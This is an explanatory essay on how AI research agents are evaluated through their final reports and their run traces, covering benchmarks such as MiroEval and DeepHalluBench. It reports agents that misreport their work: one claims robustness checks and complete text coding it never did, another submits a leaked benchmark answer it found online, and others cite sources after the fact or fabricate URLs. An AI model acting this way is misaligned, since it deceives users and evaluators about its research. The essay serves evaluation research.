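# Evaluating AI research agents by their reports and by the research behind them

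## What a research agent does and what can be graded

A research agent is an AI system that takes a question, searches the web, reads what it finds and writes a long report with citations. Google released Deep Research in December 2024, and OpenAI released its own product under the same name in February 2025. Vendors now use "deep research" for the whole category, and much of the technical literature calls these systems deep research agents. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) described an agent that works for 5 to 30 minutes on one prompt and can draw on hundreds of online sources. OpenAI also reported that the agent sometimes invented facts or drew wrong inferences, could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

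Such weaknesses are hard to see in a finished report because an invented sentence looks like a sound one. Output-level evaluation grades only the final report or answer. Process-level evaluation also grades the steps the agent took to produce it, so it depends on the records kept from the run.

### One run, from question to report

Suppose a user asks for a report on the market for electric cargo bikes in Denmark. The agent first makes a plan that splits the request into smaller jobs, such as finding the size of the market and the main manufacturers. Google's product shows this plan to the user, who can revise or approve it, according to the launch announcement, *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024). Planning produces a list of intended tasks, sometimes as a structured file.

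Then the agent searches. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the agent's options to two tools and a command to stop. The search tool takes a query and returns a ranked list, in which each entry has a title, a web address and a snippet (the few lines of text that a search engine shows under a link). The fetch tool takes one address and returns the text of that page. The record of the agent's research therefore contains each query with its list of results, and each fetched address with either the page's text or an error, for instance because the page no longer exists or blocks automated visitors. An agent can copy a figure from a snippet without fetching the page.

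The agent takes notes as it gathers material. In the multi-agent system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, a planner writes the plan, several researcher sub-agents each write a one-page note, and a registry lists every web address that the sub-agents verified. The writer of the report draws on all of these. Each note usually has its own numbered references, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in the next. The guidelines for human annotators include a warning not to confuse these numbers, and a writing model could presumably confuse them too.

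The agent's notes lead it to new searches. For example, after reading about a change in Danish subsidies, it may look for sales before and after the change. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole run as a loop of planning, searching and summarising, with the final report as the last summary. When the agent stops searching, it writes the report and attaches citations to its sentences. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its agent to mark the exact words that make a claim and attach the identifiers of the search-result snippets the claim is based on.

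Yu and colleagues write the last step as r = f_θ(q, D), where r is the report, q is the user's question, D is the pool of evidence from the run, and θ is the set of language model parameters. Grading r is difficult because θ holds what the model learned in training. A sentence in r can therefore come from D or from the model's memory, and the reader cannot tell which.

All of these records, together with the report, form the trace of the run, which some papers call a trajectory. The part that lists queries, results and opened pages is the retrieval log. Outsiders often get much less than the full trace. OpenAI's product launched with a sidebar that summarises the steps and sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) reports that the programming interface for Gemini Deep Research returns the final report and its links but no browsing steps. Zhan and colleagues rebuilt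 traces from the web pages on which commercial agents display their progress, and treat them only as an observable proxy for what happened.

### Grading the report and grading the run

An output-level grader has the question and the report. It can also follow the report's links, but it has no record of which pages the agent opened. This is enough to judge whether the report answers the question, and it works for every product, including those that hide their traces. Yu and colleagues want to evaluate more than the output because a correct response can come from an invalid process, and an incorrect one gives little insight into what went wrong. The benchmark *MiroEval* (2026) scores the process as well as the report's quality and factuality, but it can score the process only for systems that expose their intermediate steps.

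Graders of either kind often start by cutting text into atomic claims, the smallest statements that they can check separately. "The market was worth €180 million in 2024 and had doubled since 2020" contains two claims, and one may be right while the other is wrong. Zhan and colleagues also cut up the agent's plans and the user's question this way. This can produce many units. Two annotators who checked 20 traces by hand had about 8,800 to label, or some 440 per trace.

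At that volume, many evaluators use an LLM judge, a language model that scores a report or a trace. In a study by Yu and colleagues, people first read a sample of traces and listed typical errors, and a model then sorted errors into those categories at scale.

### Three questions about one claim

Asking whether a claim in a report is "correct" combines three questions, which differ in their evidence scope, the set of documents a grader checks the claim against. Factuality is whether the claim is true, judged by anything on the open web. Citation support is whether the page cited for the claim supports it. Traceability is whether the trace, the record of what the agent retrieved and worked out during the run, can account for the claim.

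In an invented example, the report on cargo bikes contains the sentence "The Danish market for electric cargo bikes was worth €180 million in 2024", with a link to a trade association's page. The figure is true and the page contains it. But according to the retrieval log, the agent never opened the page, and the figure appears in no snippet, note or other page from the run. The claim passes on factuality and citation support but fails on traceability. It also counts as a fabrication under Zhan and colleagues' definition, a claim that the evidence in the recorded run does not support. The model most likely remembered the number from its training and attached a plausible URL.

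A reader who only wants the number has lost nothing here. The failure matters to someone who must decide how far to trust the agent's next report, because an agent that writes figures from memory will sometimes remember them wrongly. Small changes to the story move the failure from one question to another:

| What happened in the run | Factuality | Citation support | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
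| The agent opened the cited page and copied a true figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent never retrieved the figure, but the cited page contains it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The agent opened the cited page and copied a figure that the association had got wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent read the true figure on a statistics office's page and cited the association's page, which lacks it | Yes | No | Yes |
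| The agent found no figure, made up a false one and cited a general page about cargo bikes | No | No | No |

The case with the statistics office is a misattribution, because the agent retrieved a document that supports the claim but cited one that does not. A grader who checks only the cited page cannot tell whether the agent misattributed the claim or made it up.

Opening a page is neither necessary nor sufficient for traceability. If a search snippet had contained the €180 million figure, the claim would be traceable even though the agent never opened the page. But a snippet can easily cut off the year or the definition of the market, and Yu and colleagues list reliance on snippets as a separate error, which they call surface-level skimming. An agent can also open a page without seeing all of it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* describes an agent, QUEST, that visits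 a high share of the pages it cites but sees only extracts filtered for what it was looking for.

A citation can be present, and its source relevant, without supporting the claim. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that current systems often confuse these three properties. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses are fabricated. It treats this as a separate failure, which tests of citation support tend to overlook by assuming that the cited page exists. A complete trace doesn't guarantee that claims can be traced to their sources either, because records of an agent's actions often fail to show which source backs which claim (*From Fluent to Verifiable*, 2026).

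A claim can pass all three tests even if the model did not use the page it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines citation faithfulness as requiring that the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the sentence from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. The output is identical to that of a model that relied on the page, so Wallat and colleagues conjecture that evaluators need to see the process as well as the citation. In their experiments, models attached up to 57 percent of citations after the fact in this way.

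*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control that the earlier study lacked. A small, seven-billion-parameter model answered questions from five passages and cited them. The experimenters then pasted four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model moved its citation to the altered passage for 14.0 and 14.8 percent of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1 percent on a third, and 2.9 percent on a set drawn from the wider web. Three search agents that other groups had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers, showed no clear improvement. The agents could not run their own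 searches in this test, so the rates are weak evidence about commercial products. They do show why a trace can establish that a figure was in front of the model, but not that the model took it from there.

### Where the ideas come from

The usual test for citation support comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google, 2021). The paper calls a statement s "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies source passages P and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The statement has to make sense on its own, so "He was 25 years old" does not qualify until it is clear that "he" is George Harrison and the time is the release of his first solo album. A passage that gives only Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date then supports the statement, because the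 hearer can subtract one from the other. The definition deliberately excludes truth and treats source quality as a separate matter, so the trade association's wrong figure would pass.

Traceability can use the same test, with the whole run as P. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on agents that write scientific papers, notes that earlier research assumed a small set of passages written for people. The runs it examines instead contain thousands of machine-written entries, many with the same value for different quantities, so the harder task is to establish which entry a claim refers to.

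The contrast between grading results and grading steps comes from work on training models to solve mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on the final result with feedback on each reasoning step, using grade-school problems. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. A model trained on these labels to score solutions was used to pick the best of many attempts at each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78 percent of the test problems, clearly beating a scorer trained on final results. The two scorers were trained on different data, but a smaller, controlled comparison also favored the one trained on steps.

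Both groups found correct answers reached through faulty steps. Uesato and colleagues found that a model trained only on final answers and a model trained on worked solutions gave wrong answers about equally often, at 23.5 and 22.3 percent. Among the problems that each got right, however, human raters found at least one bad step in 19.8 percent of the first model's solutions and 11.4 percent of the second's. These estimates are noisy. They fall to 7.9 and 4.8 percent if both raters had to see an error, and rise to 31.7 and 18.0 percent if one was enough. In one solution about a man who changes face masks, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct total of 12. Lightman and colleagues had the same problem in their training data, since a check of the final answer marks such solutions as correct. In their controlled comparison, training on whole-solution labels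 from a strong step-by-step scorer produced a better model than training on labels from final-answer checks. They attributed the difference to the scorer's better handling of these solutions.

Uesato and colleagues expected mathematics to be a favourable case for grading by the final answer. A wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong, so checking the answer indirectly checks the steps. Checking a research report doesn't check the research in the same way, because an agent can write a true sentence about cargo bikes without reading anything. There is also no single right answer to compare a report with, since two good reports on the same market may cover different ground and reach different conclusions.

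A research agent's steps are also harder to grade than lines of algebra, which are either valid or not. A search that returns nothing may still have been sensible to try. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's individual actions is not clear-cut, and that trainers have to estimate it from the eventual outcome. For a research agent, that outcome is the report, and its quality is also a matter of judgment.

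## What grading the final report shows and what it misses

Graders who have only the report must decide what a good one would contain. Most of them write a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or an LLM judge checks one at a time. A rubric for the cargo-bike report might require a dated figure for the size of the Danish market, the names of the main manufacturers and an explanation of how sales changed after the subsidies changed. Many evaluators also grade factuality separately by checking the report's statements against the open web.

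### Where the criteria come from

*ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark that took over 2,800 hours of human work, pairs realistic prompts from many fields with more than 2,500 expert-written criteria on factual grounding, soundness of reasoning and clarity. Even leading agents, including Google's and OpenAI's deep research products, met fewer than 68 percent of the criteria on average. They lost points mostly by missing context that the prompt only implied or by reasoning poorly about the material they had found. Graders can use such a rubric to identify in detail what a report lacks, but not to determine whether the agent never found the missing material or found it and left it out.

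Writing criteria for every prompt takes a lot of work. *DEER* (2025) instead applies a single taxonomy that experts agreed on, with 7 dimensions and 25 subdimensions, to 50 report-writing tasks in 13 fields. Graders have to judge some dimensions on the whole report but can check others claim by claim.

Any rubric also depends on somebody's idea of a complete report, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, measured how much. They collected 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions and used language models to extract the questions that analysts keep asking about one type of subject. For oil and gas producers, one question is which capabilities give a firm an advantage over comparable firms, and whether the advantage can last. Each question has several required results, such as a comparison with named competitors, and each result has yes-or-no checkpoints.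 The score for a result is the share of checkpoints that the report passes. It drops to zero if the report offers a substitute that the rubric excludes, for example an industry average in place of named competitors. With t_q as the mean score of the results under question q, the completeness of a report is

T = 100 × Σ w_q t_q / Σ w_q

The weight w_q is 10 for questions that most of the analysts' reports address and 20 for less common questions that call for deeper analysis.

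A single analyst's report typically covered only 54 percent of the questions for its type. When Wang and colleagues graded agents only on the questions that one report covered, completeness scores rose by 10.5 points and the ranking of the ten agents changed. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. A rubric based on a single reference report therefore partly measures how closely the agent's report resembles it.

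A report can also be complete without being correct. The judges in this study had no web access and did not assess facts, so an agent could pass a checkpoint on comparable figures with invented ones. The judges' decisions are open to dispute too. The first author, a finance graduate student, graded 300 checkpoints without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the two judges 74.3 and 71.7 percent of the time, or a κ of 0.49 and 0.43 after correcting for chance agreement. The judges agreed with each other more (κ of 0.71), which suggests that they share some tendencies that a human grader does not.

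### MiroEval and its two grades for one report

The team behind *MiroEval*, released in March 2026, has a language model write the rubric for each task. The benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 30 come with attachments such as images, PDFs and spreadsheets, and the team ran it on 13 systems. The rubric for every task includes coverage, insight, instruction-following and clarity. For tasks without attachments, the model adds one to three dimensions of its own. For a comparison of policies in several countries, it might add "policy pragmatism". Then it divides each dimension d into criteria c, sets weights for both, and explains its choices. An LLM judge scores each criterion from 0 to 10, and the synthesis grade is

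S = Σ_d W_d Σ_c w_{d,c} s_{d,c}

where s_{d,c} is the score on a criterion, the dimension weights W_d add up to 1, and so do the criterion weights w_{d,c} within each dimension. The formula makes the rubric flexible, but it also lets a model's opinion enter twice, first on what matters and then on how well the report does it.

The factuality grade comes from an agent that cuts the report into statements and searches the web and any attachments for evidence on each. It labels a statement as right, wrong, in conflict (when sources disagree) or unknown. The grade is the share of right statements, averaged over the tasks, so a statement that the agent cannot verify costs as much as a false one. These are the results of four of the systems on the 70 tasks without attachments:

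| System | Synthesis | Factuality | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 3,746 | 161 | 673 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 73.8 | 83.3 | 3,335 | 170 | 496 |
| Kimi-K2.5 Deep Research | 75.7 | 65.4 | 3,702 | 595 | 1,256 |
| Manus-1.6-Max Wide Research | 55.4 | 72.6 | 1,972 | 191 | 459 |

Kimi scores higher than OpenAI's product on synthesis but almost 18 points lower on factuality. Its reports contain about 79 checkable statements each, and more than one in ten is wrong. Manus has the lowest synthesis grade of all 13 systems, but it scores higher on factuality than several systems with much better synthesis grades. Its reports contain about 37 checkable statements each, of which 7 percent are wrong. A buyer who compared only synthesis grades would choose Kimi over OpenAI and rule out Manus without seeing these differences in factuality.

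The factuality score counts unknown statements against an agent as well as false ones. More than a fifth of Kimi's statements are unknown, and some of them may be true but obscure. An agent that reports only well-documented facts has an advantage under this rule.

A test of 13 research agents shows a similar split. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research scored highest overall for report quality, while OpenAI's o3 Deep Research had the highest citation accuracy, at 66 percent.

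MiroMind, the company that made *MiroEval*, also makes MiroThinker, which ranks first. On the tasks without attachments, MiroThinker-H1 scores 77.5 overall and OpenAI's product scores 76.7, averaged across synthesis, factuality and process. The MiroMind team modelled 65 of the 100 tasks on requests from internal tests of MiroMind's own product and generated the other 35 from current web trends. Among the tasks without attachments, MiroThinker-H1 leads by 76.0 to 74.2 on those modelled on the internal tests, and OpenAI's product leads by 79.3 to 79.0 on the generated ones. These gaps are small and could be due to chance, but MiroThinker's first place is hardly independent evidence. The contrast between Kimi and Manus is less open to this objection, since both are competitors' products.

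The scores also depend on the judge. When the team replaced its GPT judge with Gemini, overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points, but the order of the systems stayed the same. The scores are therefore more useful as a ranking than as marks out of 100.

### How far a fact check can go

Checking facts is difficult even for specialists. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave people with PhD-level expertise a set of claims, with some known-answer claims hidden among them. Without assistance, the experts judged only 60.8 percent of the hidden claims correctly. An expert's first verdict is therefore a poor standard for testing automatic fact-checkers. The paper proposes treating labels as open to revision. When a fact-checker's verdict conflicts with a label, an auditor reviews the fact-checker's evidence and settles the dispute.

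Checking a report's cited sources can raise or lower its rubric score. In *CompareDR* (2026), judges scored the reports, then a verification step compared claims with their sources and used the findings to revisit scores on the relevant criteria. One report's evidence score fell from 4 to 3 because it had used evidence about a system called GoLo to support statements about different equipment. In another case, the evidence score rose from 4 to 5. But the verification step also confused publication years, and it sometimes lowered a score only because it could not open a source.

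Some evaluations can expose unsupported statements, weak sourcing and overconfidence from the answer and its links, without any record of the run. One example is *DeepTRACE*, an audit framework for generative search engines and research agents. Its eight measures are based on failures that a community of users identified. To compute them, DeepTRACE splits the answer into statements and records in tables which sources each statement cites and which sources support it.

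Omissions are harder to catch in this way. Suppose the cargo-bike report contains the sentence "Sales doubled after the subsidy", and the source found this only in Copenhagen. The statement has a citation and sounds precise, and a checker may well accept it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* contains a five-point scale for such losses, which depends on how much repair the claim needs:

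- 1: The claim needs no repair, because the omitted details do not change the message.
- 2: An added detail would be more exact but would leave the message largely as it is.
- 3: An important condition is missing, and the claim is defensible only with it.
- 4: The writer left out or played down strong counterevidence or a decisive limitation, so the conclusion has to become much narrower or more mixed.
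- 5: The message is wrong and needs replacing, even if no source directly contradicts it.

The sentence about Copenhagen would probably get a 3. If two larger studies had found no effect on sales, it would get a 4 or a 5. A grader has to read the evidence to assign these scores, because the report doesn't show what its author left out.

### Right answers without much research

The gap between a good output and good research is easiest to measure on questions with short answers. BrowseComp, a well-known test of search agents, has 1,266 questions that supposedly require long browsing. Agents are scored only on their final answers, which are short and easy to mark. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much these scores reflect searching.

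The experimenters first took away all tools. They gave each model four attempts per question and counted a success if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5, an open model from a Chinese company, still answered 44.5 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly. Across six models and four benchmarks, success rates without tools ranged from 20.4 to 62.0 percent.

Next, the experimenters gave the models a search tool over a fixed library of documents, after removing the documents that earlier annotators had marked as supporting each answer. All six models did worse with this tool than with no tools. The average fell from 26.1 to 6.2 percent. MiniMax M2.5 got only 8.0 percent right, down from 44.5 percent without tools, and Kimi-K2.6 got 2.3 percent, down from 25.5.

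Fan and colleagues conclude that agents often guess an answer from memory and use the search to confirm it, which they call intrinsic knowledge dependence. The experiment with the missing documents is weaker evidence for this than the size of the drop suggests. The library still contained "hard negatives", documents that look relevant but don't support the answer, and these may have misled the models. It is also debatable whether a model should keep its first guess when it finds no support. Fan and colleagues count the loss of a correct guess as a failure, but a careful reader of a research report would not want a figure from memory without a source.

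The traces give more direct evidence, which the answers alone could not provide. The experimenters looked for where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model's own reasoning rather than from anything it had retrieved, and the share exceeded 60 percent late in the run. When a search did return a document that supported the answer, the four models in this analysis used it only 24.7 to 32.2 percent of the time. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds, so the measure leaves out anything that a model came back to later.

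To keep models from answering from memory, Fan and colleagues built a new test of 335 questions, each depending on an obscure fact from the 90 days before the question was written. Without tools, every model scored below 2 percent. With tools, the 11 models scored between 28.0 and 43.2 percent, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. The two tests were about equally hard for people, who solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the new ones. The ranking of the seven open models also changed, with GLM 5.1 falling from first to third and DeepSeek v3.2 rising from last to second.

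*EvoBrowseComp* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its 800 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, come from an automated process that draws on recent web pages and discards popular topics. Even leading models got fewer than half of the questions right with web tools and fewer than 11 percent without them. To avoid generating tasks that models could complete without research, the *MiroEval* team had a model answer each candidate question from memory and kept only those it answered inadequately. This cut the pool from 96 to 50 before a final selection by hand.

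These tests have short answers, while a report on the Danish market contains dozens of claims, many too obscure for a model to remember, so the share of a report that comes from memory could be quite different from 44.5 percent. But the tests do show that a good score on familiar questions does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, which are presumably the questions people most need a research agent for.

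### Answers that leaked from the test

An agent can also score well by finding the test's answers online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, ran three search agents from Perplexity on established tests and logged every source they retrieved. For about 3 percent of the 2,500 expert questions in one test, Humanity's Last Exam, the agents retrieved a copy of the question with its answer from HuggingFace, a site where researchers share datasets. In one run, the agent worked out its own answer, then found the official one and submitted that instead.

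Leaked questions could just be easier, so Han and colleagues ran the affected questions again with HuggingFace blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 percent. The effect on an overall score is small, though differences between leading models on this test can also be small. The 3 percent figure leaves out copies on other sites. When the researchers excluded pages published after each test's release, scores on two of the three tests fell further. Papers, blogs and discussions may have leaked answers too, or the filter may have removed useful pages. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a HuggingFace page, so the 3 percent rate does not apply to research agents in general.

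The problem affects multiple sites and tests. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports stronger signs of leakage on older tests such as MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that forums and exam-preparation sites often republish. Recent tests also leaked, mainly through research papers, data-hosting sites and forum discussions. The US standards institute NIST calls internet access during an evaluation a common cause of such leaks. It adds that a similar problem can occur even when no copy of the test is online, because an agent given a task based on a real past event may find out how people solved it at the time. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's finding that agents' searches can leave traces on the web that later agents may find.

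Report benchmarks have a similar weakness when their rubrics come from published reports, because an agent might find those reports in a search. Wang and colleagues, whose rubric came from analysts' reports, told their agents not to use other institutions' research conclusions as evidence. If an agent broke this rule and paraphrased its source, the report would not look suspicious to the judge, but the log would contain the page the agent had used.

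### Work that never happened

Reports also make claims about how the work was done, which a grader who sees only the report is least able to check. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two texts on heredity and environment. The agent reported that, as a robustness check, it had catalogued 30 passages in one text and 14 in the other. The code it ran contains no such catalogue. It contains 10 features for one text and 11 for the other, each with a score the agent assigned by hand. The agent also reported that it had coded both texts in full, although its downloads had broken off partway. An LLM judge gave the report full marks on every dimension because the grading did not compare the report with the executed code.

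We can't tell from this single case how often agents invent methods. It is still a serious failure, because the agent invented a validation step, which is meant to give readers a reason to trust the result. An agent can improve its rubric score by adding such a paragraph.

Agents that run their own experiments have more ways to produce a paper that looks sound but isn't. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes four failures in systems that automate scientific research: poorly chosen benchmarks, leaked data, misused metrics and selection of results after the fact. The last is especially hard to detect from the paper alone. If an agent runs twenty versions of an experiment and reports only the best, the other nineteen results appear only in the logs. A web research agent could do something similar by finding four estimates of a market's size and reporting only the largest.

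Misattribution may be a more common problem than outright invention. It was the typical failure in the scientific papers that *Beyond fabrication* examines. The agents had done the work and recorded the results, but then reported some of the numbers as if they belonged to a different quantity. Searching the log for such a number won't reveal the error, because the number is real and appears there.

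### The case for grading only the output

The best argument for grading the final report is that the report is what people use. On this view, relying on memory is a fault only if it makes reports worse, and in that case better questions will reveal it. The two tests on recent facts support this argument, since both grade only the final answer. Benchmark makers can also reduce leakage by replacing their questions regularly, but neither this nor better questions would help someone reading a particular report.

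Good research can also take many routes. An agent that finds the right table at the statistics office with one query has done better than one that needed thirty, but a grader who rewards wide searching might prefer the second. A grader with a fixed list of expected steps might penalize a route nobody had thought of. Fan and colleagues interpret very short runs on BrowseComp as a sign that the agent already suspected the answer, but a short run can also mean that the first query was good.

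This is a sound objection to grading an agent on whether it followed the expected steps, but it doesn't apply to checking whether the agent took the steps it reports. The catalogue of 30 passages would be fabricated whatever route the agent had chosen, and so would a claim to have read a text in full when it had not.

Process grading also requires a system that exposes its steps. Han and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Perplexity's agents because the other companies' APIs offered too few controls over sources. For many products, outsiders can grade only the output. This is a reason to use output grades, but it isn't evidence that the hidden research was sound.

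Process-level evaluation also takes a lot of effort. *From Fluent to Verifiable* reports that independent evaluators of the AI Scientist, an automated research system, spent hours going through code and logs to work out what the agent had actually optimised, which took almost as much effort as the original research would have. The paper therefore calls an agent auditable only if verifying a claim takes far less effort than producing it (E_verify ≪ E_generate). A system fails this test if reviewers have to reconstruct its reasoning from raw logs. The effort involved is a good reason to demand better records and to avoid grading every run by hand.

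Someone who only wants to choose between products may not need to evaluate the research process. In *MiroEval*, the process score correlates at 0.88 with the average of the synthesis and factuality grades, so grading the output alone gives a fair idea of which systems research well. But the correlation is across whole systems, and a system with good average grades can still report a validation step it never performed.

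## Turning a run into a record that can be checked

Research agents differ in what they record of a run and in how much of it their makers show to outsiders. The raw record is also hard to use because it lists plans, tool output and notes in the order they appeared, so evaluators usually rebuild it into steps and links before scoring.

### What a full trace would hold

Each item in a full trace lets a grader make a different check. If an item is missing, the grader can't make that check, even if the rest of the trace is complete.

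| Item in the trace | What a grader cannot check without it |
|---|---|
| Search queries | Whether the agent looked for evidence against its conclusion, or searched at all before reporting that no data exist |
| Result lists with snippets | Whether a figure came from a snippet, and whether the agent passed over a better source |
| Text of each opened page, with the time of retrieval | Whether the page contained the claim when the agent read it |
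| Notes | Whether an error arose in reading the page or in writing the report |
| Drafts | Whether the agent dropped a qualification or a contrary finding while editing |
| Citations and their positions in the report | Which source the agent offers for which statement |

The time of retrieval matters because web pages change. Suppose the trade association revises its estimate of the Danish cargo-bike market from €180 million to €195 million a week after the run. A grader who follows the link will find €195 million on the page but €180 million in the report, and the agent will appear to have made a mistake. A dated copy of the page would show the grader that the agent read it correctly. The trace should also hold the text that the model received, which may be much shorter than the page. QUEST, for example, receives only filtered extracts.

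Agents that run code need further records. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system for scientific research that keeps checkpoints, memory files and a version history. Separate audit agents can search this material to find out where a result came from. In the read-only setup, the auditors cannot change the original files and must save their own scripts in a separate directory, so a reader can tell them apart from the research agent's code.

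### What developers and users can see

Developers use an API to send questions to a research agent and receive the results in their own programs. According to OpenAI's *Introduction to the Deep Research API*, the output includes reasoning summaries, web searches with their queries, and code executions, each labelled by type. The final answer comes with a list of citations. In an example in *Deep research*, OpenAI's guide for developers, the citation has a web address, a page title and two numbers, 123 and 145, which mark where it starts and ends in the answer. A grader can use these numbers to find the citation, but the 22 characters between them would rarely hold a whole claim, so the grader still has to decide which words the source is meant to support. Parallel, another company with a research API, returns citations in the same format and can attach several sources to one stretch of text.

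Developers receive some records only if they request them. OpenAI's *websocket events*, a reference page, lists optional fields for the sources of a web search, the output of code and the results of a file search. A developer who did not plan to grade the run may not have requested these fields, and so may have a less complete log than the API could have supplied. Developers can also request the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which they can pass back to the model in a later turn but cannot read.

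Even a search log can have gaps. In *Multiple issues using `web_search_preview` with gpt-5*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer shared an API response from August 2025. The response marks a web search as completed, but the query field and the preceding reasoning summary are both empty. A grader could tell from it that the model had searched, but not what it had searched for. This is a single report about a general-purpose model, so it doesn't show how often such gaps occur in research agents' logs.

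Google's API, like its consumer product, can return the agent's plan for approval before the research starts. According to *Gemini Deep Research agent*, Google's documentation for an April 2026 preview version, developers can also turn on "thinking summaries" and receive a list of steps. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* found no browsing steps in the API's output, so what a developer sees may depend on the version and settings. A plan and a summary of the model's thinking do not replace a list of the pages the agent opened.

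Consumer products show their progress on a web page meant for people to read, and usually don't provide a log that software can process. Many evaluators still work from these pages, partly because of cost. Zhan and colleagues found the APIs of commercial agents too expensive for their study. *MiroEval* also used the products' own interfaces, and collected all its reports with automated tools in March 2026.

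### From a raw log to steps

*MiroEval* found raw logs too noisy and too varied in form to score directly. It first divides each log into units that each cover one activity, such as planning, acquiring information, inspecting evidence, drawing an interim conclusion or correcting an error. It then works out which units depend on which, and finally extracts the key findings, the main things the agent established during the run.

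One task asked which companies had hired graduates of China's "985" universities, a group of leading institutions, between 2023 and 2025. Public-sector jobs did not count. The log of MiroThinker-H1 became a short sequence of units: plan, search, read, search, read, analyse, verify, synthesise. The team extracted three findings from it:

- Public data were too incomplete for a reliable ranking of employers.
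- Many universities' reports mixed companies with public bodies.
- Companies' hiring plans gave a hint of scale but could not stand in for actual hires.

The log of an earlier version, MiroThinker-1.7, became a longer sequence, mostly of repeated searches and page retrievals, with little verification. This difference is easy to see in the units and would be tedious to find in the raw logs. But dividing a log into units requires judgement. An agent might write, "The association's figure looks low, so I will compare it with the statistics office's." One evaluator could record this as a single planning step, and another as an inspection of evidence followed by a plan to verify it. Any score that depends on the number of verification steps would then differ between them.

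Zhan and colleagues had to recover the log before they could divide it. For their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, they wrote parsers that read the code of the web page where a product shows its progress. With the help of language models, the parsers separate the agent's running commentary from the web addresses and arrange everything into loops of planning, searching and summarising. The researchers then compared the result with the page as a browser displays it, to check whether the parser had added, dropped or reordered anything.

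Next, a language model splits the plans into single actions and the summaries into atomic claims. It extracts one finding and one planned action from "I found some roles, but I need to search more". It keeps conditions attached to their actions, so "search for issues in this module that have this label" remains one unit. The model is also instructed to leave out speculation, so "This approach likely improved performance by 15%" produces no unit, whereas the same sentence without "likely" would produce a claim. This rule keeps the units checkable, but it also lets an agent keep a doubtful claim out of the count by hedging it.

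In the audit of 20 traces mentioned earlier, the two annotators checked the pipeline's parsing, splitting and later verdicts, which took 25 to 50 person-hours per pass. In the first round, they found discrepancies in 71 percent of the units, most of them critical. The researchers revised their prompts, and the share fell to about 46 percent in the second round and 4 percent in the third. These figures cover the whole evaluation, so they do not give an error rate for the parsers alone. The three rounds also appear to have used the same 20 traces. If so, the error rate on new traces may well be higher than 4 percent.

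A parser can recover only what the provider displays, which is why Zhan and colleagues call their traces "observable proxies". Grok's web interface displayed no planning steps, so they left three of its six scores blank: how often planned steps departed from the user's request, how much of the request the agent neglected, and how often it based later steps on earlier errors. Their analysis of how errors spread through a run covered only Gemini, OpenAI's product and an open-source agent from Salesforce, because the other three agents did not show enough of their intermediate work.

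If a ranking ignored blank scores and averaged the rest, a company could improve its agent's position by hiding the steps at which the agent does badly. Missing logs can also distort the scores that remain. If the interface leaves out a page that the agent read, a true claim from that page can look fabricated in DeepHalluBench's claim checks. *MiroEval* lists unlogged steps as one possible reason why so little of some reports could be traced to the research.

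### From steps to a graph

A chronological log shows the order of an agent's steps, but not which earlier steps each one depends on. An agent may read a page about subsidies, then one about manufacturers, and base its next conclusion only on the first. *Atlas* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting long runs, therefore calls chronological logs a poor representation of complex work. The usual alternative is a provenance graph, in which points (nodes) stand for steps, data or claims, and arrows (edges) link each one to those it depends on.

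Developers can build the graph after the run or during it. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that reconstructs the dependencies from a finished log. This works with existing logs, but according to the paper, no benchmark with known correct graphs exists, so nobody yet knows how accurate the reconstructed links are. The software has also not been tested on very long traces.

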